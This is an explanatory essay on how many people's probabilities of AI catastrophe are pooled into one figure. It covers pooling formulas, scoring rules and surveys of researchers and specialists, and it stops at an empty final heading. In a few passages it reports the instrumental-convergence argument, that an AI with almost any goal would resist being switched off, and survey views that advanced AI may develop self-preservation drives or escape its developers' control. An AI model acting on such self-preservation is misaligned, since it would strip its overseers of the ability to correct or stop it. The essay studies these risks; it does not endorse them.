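# Whose probabilities count in a pooled estimate of AI catastrophe

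## What a pooled estimate of AI catastrophe is made of

A pooled estimate of AI catastrophe combines many people's judgments into one probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. Each person's judgment is called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and online writers on AI risk, and became more widely known in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

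Other people give very different numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A legislator who wants one number can choose one estimate or combine several. Combining estimates is an old problem in other fields. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) introduces it with a meteorologist who has several conflicting forecasts and must advise the governor of Florida on whether to evacuate Miami before a hurricane.

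A pooled estimate of AI catastrophe has four parts: a group of people (the constituency), a question, a set of weights, and a formula for combining the answers (the pooling rule). Changing any one of them can change the estimate severalfold, even if nobody changes their mind.

A pooled estimate combines credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1, so 0.05 means 5%. The definition doesn't require evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given a figure of 10% to 20%, and Axios also quotes him saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A credence can come from years of study or from a gut feeling, and a pooling rule treats the two alike unless it gives them different weights.

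### The event in the question

Two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included forecasts of both AI extinction and AI catastrophe. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, defines extinction as a human population below 5,000 and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament's superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a median probability more than five times as high as AI extinction by the same date. Choosing which figure to quote as "the forecasters' p(doom)" therefore makes a large difference before any pooling begins.

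Disempowerment is harder to define than extinction. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked published AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent has to decide which losses of power are as bad as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives a good reason to accept this vagueness: a question about extinction alone leaves out outcomes that worry people just as much, such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, or a war whose survivors live at subsistence level for good. Greaves considers counting any event roughly as bad as premature extinction as an existential catastrophe. But then answers depend on respondents' ethics,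 because people who disagree about how bad extinction is will also disagree about which other events are as bad.

If AI systems ran the world and humans lived on, richer than before, many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would call that an existential catastrophe, according to *Quick polls on AGI doom*. It would meet neither XPT definition, since nobody need die. Nor would it count in a later Forecasting Research Institute project, whose main outcome was extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, a member of that team, explained in a forum comment that collapse meant world output under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years. If an AI-designed plague instead killed a billion people in a year and civilisation recovered, that would count as an XPT catastrophe but would not meet any of the other definitions.

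The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use it for harms that affect about 10% of humanity and allow recovery, including mass unemployment as well as death. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, sets the threshold at over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. A million deaths is less than one eight-hundredth of the XPT threshold. The experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24, a more than 10% chance of meeting the study's threshold within five years. It would be a mistake to compare that 10% with Hubinger's.

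A forecasting question about catastrophe also needs to specify the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, has separate questions about a catastrophe from any source and one "directly caused by AI", according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A nuclear war that began with an AI-assisted cyberattack might or might not count as directly caused by AI.

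The questions also differ in their deadlines. The XPT asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100. ESPAI used three versions of its extinction question, one with a limit of 100 years and two with no limit. A coherent person's probability for an event with no deadline can't be lower than their probability for the same event by a given date, and it may be much higher if they expect AI to develop slowly. Some questions also contain a condition. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asks for the probability of doom given AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work). A person who gives AGI a 50% chance this century, and doom a 20% chance if AGI arrives, has a conditional probability of 20% and an unconditional one of about 10%, and people quote both kinds of figure as p(doom).

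The choice of outcome and time frame can greatly change how far apart forecasters are. The project with the collapse definition had 22 participants, divided into those worried about AI and those sceptical of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median of 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics with 0.12%. On a broader question, about whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%, so most of the more than hundredfold gap disappeared. The groups were small, and the organisers recruited them because they disagreed.

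Respondents' answers don't always follow the logic of the questions' wording. One ESPAI version asked only about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". On any natural reading, that is a special case of the general question about AI advances, so its probability should be no higher. But its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different researchers answered each version, so the inconsistency is between the two samples rather than within any one person's answers.

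### From many answers to one

Suppose three people have answered the same well-defined question, with 1%, 5% and 50%.

The most familiar way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic mean. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) gives the standard form. If person i has credence pᵢ and weight wᵢ, then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights the three answers give (1 + 5 + 50) / 3, or 18.7%.

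The median here is 5%, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. It would be 5% whether the highest answer was 10% or 99%.

Pooling by the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). The three answers become 1/99, 5/95 and 1, or about 0.0101, 0.0526 and 1. The pooled odds O are the nth root of the product of these odds, here the cube root, which is about 0.081. Converting O back into a probability with O / (1 + O) gives about 7.5%. If the respondents have unequal weights, each person's odds are raised to the power of that person's weight before the multiplication, and no root is needed.

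Statisticians also call this logarithmic or geometric pooling, and philosophers often describe it differently. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), for example, takes the geometric mean of the credences in each possible outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the three answers, the geometric mean is 6.3% for "catastrophe" and 77.8% for "no catastrophe". These add up to 84.1%, and dividing 6.3 by 84.1 gives 7.5% again.

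The same three answers therefore give a headline figure of 5%, 7.5% or 18.7%, depending on how they are pooled. In the linear pool (the mean), the 50% answer supplies 16.7 of the 18.7 points. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for the logarithmic pool (the geometric mean of odds) because it lets an expert's low probability substantially affect the result, which linear pooling does not. If the 1% answer is replaced with 0.01%, the linear pool falls only from 18.7% to 18.3%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 7.5% to 1.7%. But a single answer of exactly 0 makes the whole logarithmic pool 0, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the formula is undefined. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT answers, leaves out the zeros when it computes its summary figures.

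Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the correct rule depends on how the answers came about. Averaging is right when exactly one of several alternative accounts applies and each is weighted by its chance of applying. The geometric rule is right when the respondents are all reporting on the same evidence, or when they all exaggerate it by the same factor. Another rule, which multiplies the odds without taking a root, is right when each person has independent evidence and all started from even odds. For the three answers, it gives about 0.05%.

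That last rule looks hopeless for AI catastrophe, because the people who answer these surveys have mostly seen the same systems and arguments. Choosing between the other two is harder, because it depends on why the person who says 50% disagrees with the others, and no formula can determine that. Averaging makes sense if that person has a different theory of how AI will develop that might be true, but the geometric rule is better if they have overreacted to facts that everyone shares.

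### Weights and scores

So far each person's answer has counted equally. The linear pool falls to 7.1% if the three people have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the order of their answers, and rises to 31.6% if those weights are reversed.

Three weighting schemes matter for AI risk. Equal weighting gives each of n respondents a weight of 1/n. Performance weighting, such as Roger Cooke's well-known method, gives more weight to respondents who were accurate on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. Expertise weighting gives more weight to people who know the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Choosing whose estimates to include is also a drastic form of weighting, because everyone left out gets a weight of zero.

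To weight forecasters by accuracy, the organisers need a way to measure it. One measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but of little use.

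The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while 50% always scores 0.25. The squaring has a purpose. If a person's real credence is q, the score that person expects from stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so nobody can expect to gain by shading the answer.

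The Brier score barely separates forecasters on a single question about a rare event. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025, a small difference even though the second thought the risk was five times as large. It would take hundreds of similar questions to find out who was closer to the truth, but human extinction can happen only once.

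Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be scored in time to help. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's recipe for honest forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock agrees that there is a difficulty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Any accuracy weights in a pooled estimate of AI catastrophe must therefore be based on how well people forecast other questions.

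### Five positions

There are five main positions on whose credences should count. Some people would ask machine learning researchers and count them equally, because they know the technology. Others favour people who study AI risk, because they have spent the most time on the arguments for and against catastrophe. Others trust forecasters with a proven record, even if they know less about AI. Some would include the general public, who would bear the consequences. And some would publish no pooled figure at all, because an average of wild guesses may be mistaken for a measurement. Harford comes close to this last position when he asks whether the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI.

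The disagreement depends partly on facts about the groups. People who already fear AI may be more likely to study its risks or answer a survey about them, and people who find the idea silly may avoid both. Either tendency would bias a sample before anyone chose a formula for pooling the answers. A few answers near 100% can account for most of a mean, so it matters whether those answers were carefully considered or careless. Accuracy on questions that resolve within a year may or may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

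Expertise on AI catastrophe can't be checked against a record of past forecasts, as it can in meteorology. Organisers may therefore be tempted to judge would-be experts by whether their answers sound reasonable. If organisers do this, their own opinion of the risk will influence the weights, and the pooled figure will partly reflect that opinion.

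## The case for asking machine learning researchers and counting them equally

An organiser who wants to keep their own opinion of the risk out of the pooled figure can choose a group by a public fact unrelated to AI catastrophe, ask everyone in it, and weight all the answers equally. The usual group is machine learning researchers, and the best-known survey of them is ESPAI, which the research organisation AI Impacts has run since 2016.

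Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, make a fairly modest case for asking researchers. They argue that people who work on AI know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are well placed to make educated guesses about where it is going. The survey goes to authors at named conferences and journals, so a critic can look up who qualifies, and nobody has to decide which people seem wise about AI risk. Counting every answer equally also stops the organisers from discounting one because it looks silly to them.

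Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives another reason in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. People have often said or assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, it could reassure the public, but a survey can show that it is false. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish much about a pooled estimate, because it holds as long as many researchers take the danger seriously, even if their median answer of 5% is no closer to the truth than 0.5% or 50%.

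Grace's other argument does concern the number. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already acting on somebody's guess about the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge.

### How ESPAI works

The 2022 survey went to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 people responded. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 15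 minutes of work. About 15% of those contacted responded. With 2,778 respondents, it was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, as far as the team knew.

Most of the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so readers can compare the waves. The peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted any on its blog by January 2026.

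To keep the survey short, the organisers show most questions to a random subset of respondents. They also vary the wording at random to find out how much it affects the answers. In 2023, nearly all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe.

In one of these, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

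The other is the question about extinction or disempowerment, which had three versions. About half the respondents saw the general version, about a quarter saw the one with the 100-year limit, and the rest saw the one about losing control of AI.

### What the researchers answered

| Question in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
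| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median was higher for the question about losing control mostly because people answer in round numbers. They tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about control. A four-point difference between samples of this size could be due to chance.

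The means are higher than the medians. The general question had a mean of 16.2%, over three times its median, and the "extremely bad" outcome had a mean of 9%. The mean is also less stable. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. A legislator who followed the mean would have thought that researchers had become much less worried in a year.

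The median also varies little between kinds of researcher. It was 5% in both industry and academia, and 5% whether people took their first degree in Asia, North America or elsewhere. This supports equal weights, because giving academics twice the weight of industry researchers, for example, would hardly move the median. However, Grace and colleagues cite Baobao Zhang and others' 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%.

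In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 39% something faster. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Of those who were asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought these concerns were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold that view and also put the chance of extinction at 5%, but the combination suggests that many respondents wouldn't think a headline about scientists who fear the end of the world described them.

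### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking for any probabilities. They invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a large online archive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which follows the team's 2025 report on the same survey, covers 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI received in 2023. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers into as many as three.

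Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common topic was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The alignment and control of AI came up in 4.0% of answers, and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these two topics account for at most 8.4% of answers.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". Karanam adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future advanced AI.

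This undermines ESPAI less than it seems to, because the question is about priorities rather than probabilities. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, and is nearly certain that fake videos will disrupt elections, can reasonably name the fake videos. The two surveys also largely agree about what worries researchers most. When ESPAI asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. No pooling rule can use the 3.4%, because it is a share of people rather than a probability that anyone gave.

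The open question does cast doubt on how settled the ESPAI answers are. If extinction rarely comes to mind when researchers think about what might go wrong, many of them may have no p(doom) until they are asked for one. Only 10.3% of ESPAI respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median of 5% may therefore be closer to a first reaction than to a considered estimate.

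O'Donovan and colleagues make the more basic complaint that ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. That is a fair criticism of newspaper reports that give only the median, but it is less fair to the survey, whose organisers publish the anonymised answers and stress how widely they vary. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which people claiming to know what will happen would be unlikely to do.

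Their results also suggest where some of the disagreement comes from. About half of their respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). Some researchers may give a low p(doom) because they think dangerous AI is a long way off or impossible, rather than because they think humans would control it.

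### The dispute over the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to questions that required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built.

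Dietterich is right that the question about good and bad outcomes assumes very capable machines will exist. But the three extinction questions don't, and their medians are at least as high. If anything, that assumption should raise people's estimates of extreme harm, yet the question with it had the lower mean, 9% against 16.2%.

The format of the questions may explain this better. Someone who has to share out 100 points among five outcomes, two of them good, has to leave room for the good ones. Respondents to the extinction question give a probability for only one terrible event. Format may not account for the whole difference, because the two questions don't cover exactly the same outcomes. Some respondents may count disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Still, Dietterich's general suspicion is better supported than his example, since the way the organisers ask about catastrophe can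 change the mean a good deal, even when the respondents are largely the same people.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and was vague about what the AI could do and when. Two of the wordings partly test this, one by naming a broad mechanism, the loss of human control, and the other by setting a limit of 100 years. Neither changed the answers much, so vagueness about these points doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates. But it's slightly worrying that researchers gave much the same answer with a deadline as without one.

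Grace replied in *Scientific American* that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. According to her later AI Impacts FAQ, the team tested the questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each one meant. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example.

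She also admits that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that it's a small part. Some respondents commented about other disasters. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what the researchers said.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has had funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. Readers needn't settle the organisers' motives, because the questions and anonymised data are public and critics can point to any slanted wording, as Dietterich did.

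Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues don't include FAccT or AIES, which she described as the top venues for AI and ethics. Adding four venues in 2023 made little difference to the results, but all four publish mainstream AI research, so this is little evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered. Counting respondents equally keeps the organisers' opinions out of the weights, but the organisers still decide whom to count and what to ask, even though their list of venues is public.

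### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They add that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly, and that the survey's results also contain signs of poor forecasting.

The clearest signs are in the questions about timing. Half the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. These are two ways of asking for the same belief, but the first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but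 the forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

A large set of poor guesses sometimes has a good average, but averaging removes only the errors that point in different directions. If the format of a question pushes most people the same way, a survey of 20,000 will reproduce the mistake more precisely. The gap between 17 and 34 years is an error of this kind, because the organisers assigned the two formats at random and the groups were large.

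The research behind the XPT found a much larger effect of wording. College graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their 5% estimate is very weak evidence of the actual risk.

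Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a far smaller number. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it's hard to read all of those answers as clumsy attempts to write a tiny number. These are reasonable points about what people meant, but they don't show that the same researchers would have stuck to 5% after seeing the lightning figure, and ESPAI hasn't tested this. Grace also points out, correctly, that nobody knows which of the two formats gives more accurate answers.

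One difficulty with equal weighting is that it gives someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines the same weight as someone who has studied them. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 5%, so the median doesn't depend on either group alone. But the two groups may still differ, since Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little.

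The 71% figure may be unreliable, because elsewhere the same paper gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, and both figures can't be right if they describe the same group. The paper acknowledges that, if the difference is real, thinking about the subject may improve people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. If thinking does improve estimates, a pooled estimate should give extra weight to those who have thought hardest about AI catastrophe, and most authors at a machine learning conference are not among them.

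## The case for asking people who study AI risk

A researcher can be very good at training language models without ever having worked out how one might escape its developers' control, or what would happen afterwards. For this reason, some people want AI risk specialists to count for more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes Roman Yampolskiy's argument that most AI researchers know one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

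A specialist might know an argument that a model builder doesn't. One example is what AI safety researchers call "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. A researcher who has never heard this argument may give catastrophe a very low probability because they can't see why a machine would resist being turned off. Someone who has heard it may still reject it, but they will have a reason. Those who favor asking specialists would therefore give the second person's probability more weight, even if it is just as low.

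### What weighting by expertise requires

To weight people by expertise, an organiser has to define the field, test who is an expert in it and decide how much more the experts' estimates should count.

The domain of expertise is hard to define because AI catastrophe spans several subjects. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, know about one way things could go wrong. They may know little about how hard it is to make a pathogen or how governments behave in a crisis. A narrow definition leaves out people who understand important steps toward a catastrophe, but one broad enough to include them also lets in people who have never thought about AI.

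A survey could select specialists by job, publication record, quiz score or recommendation from other specialists. Each method would select different people. Selecting by job, for example, would leave out a professor who wrote a careful criticism of the case for AI risk and then went back to other work.

An organiser who gives specialists extra weight must also decide how much. Suppose the pool combines the 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's general extinction question, with a mean of 16.2%, and 59 specialists with a mean of 34.1%. (The specialists' figure comes from a real survey, described below, but the two surveys asked different questions, so this is only an illustration.) If everyone counts equally, the overall mean is 17.0%. If each specialist counts ten times as much as a researcher, it is 21.7%. Each specialist would have to count about 22 times as much for the two groups to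 have equal total weight, and the mean would then be about 25%. An organiser who weights people by past accuracy can derive the multiplier from their scores, but one who weights them by specialism has to make it up.

### Two surveys of specialists

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff were unusually pessimistic about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely this was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Of those he contacted, 44 replied. The median answer to the first question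 was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For the second, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

These probabilities cover more than extinction. Some respondents pointed out that a future could be much better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible.

The answers also varied widely by employer. On the second question, MIRI respondents gave a mean answer of 80% and OpenAI respondents about 21%. Another survey of the field from around the same time had 75 respondents and asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, including deliberate misuse. The answers to this broader question should have been higher, but they were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. At least five of Bensinger's 44 respondents worked at MIRI, compared with one of the 43 people who named an employer in the other survey.

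The two teams also used different criteria to choose specialists. Bensinger wanted people who researched long-term AI topics, while the other team wanted people who had "taken time to form their own views" about existential risk from AI. Both criteria are sensible. But the other team had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have lowered their answers. It therefore isn't clear how much of the difference in results came from the choice of people.

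Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did. Such a small sample proves little, but it suggests that even insiders such as Bensinger can overestimate how worried their colleagues are.

A more recent survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

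The lowest answer was 5%, also the median among machine learning researchers in ESPAI. The comparison isn't exact. The summit question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it didn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Disempowerment also seems to make up much of some respondents' totals. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad.

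The organisers warned that the group was self-selected. One critic argued that they had picked invitees partly for their shared ideas, recommended essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Another critic listed several groups that worry about AI but think differently from that circle, including MIRI and the campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought only about half of these groups were decently represented. The 25% is therefore better described as the view of one network of specialists than as the view of the field.

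### What machine learning researchers know about the arguments

The case for specialists depends on most machine learning researchers not knowing the arguments about AI risk. Field tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

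Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Have heard of it at most |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

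These figures support the claim that many model builders haven't studied the case for AI risk, but they measure vocabulary as well as understanding. In the same survey, 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, the standard principle of choosing the model with the smallest errors on its training data. Many of those people presumably train models that way. Likewise, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know the term.

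Field also found that opinions about AI tended to fall into two clusters. In what Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster, people think that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The beliefs within each cluster correlate, but they don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. For example, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

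People who knew AI safety concepts were more likely to be worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

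Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample may account for part of the correlation, because they were well informed and very worried. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave the statement "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" an average of 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions, and most of those in the sample came from the one fellowship.

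The survey included an experiment that bears on whether ignorance of the arguments causes scepticism. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings shifted opinions slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading can't replace years of study, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, such a small shift is a little surprising if ignorance of the arguments is the main reason for scepticism.

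Field reports no probabilities, only levels of agreement, so the survey can't show how much a researcher's p(doom) would change if they learned more.

### Laboratory staff and academics

Even among people who have thought about a particular danger, opinions can depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (those with the most advanced models), four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research, and whether they might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate.

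Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though the interviewers didn't ask for a p(doom). The researchers disagreed about how likely it was to get out of control. Those at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. All the company researchers had thought about the subject and said they regularly discussed it at work. Many academics had given it little thought, and one PhD student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

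Each side can explain why the other is wrong. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, which would produce a gap in opinion between the two even if working at a lab taught people nothing.

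Events since then have been closer to what the company researchers expected. A year after the interviews, Axios described "breathtaking leaps" in AI's ability to speed up AI research. That is a reason to take their views on the pace of progress seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe, which also depends on whether people can keep control of the resulting systems. Field and colleagues also report that people with similar employers tended to think alike, so ten researchers from one company may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

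### The figures of September 2026

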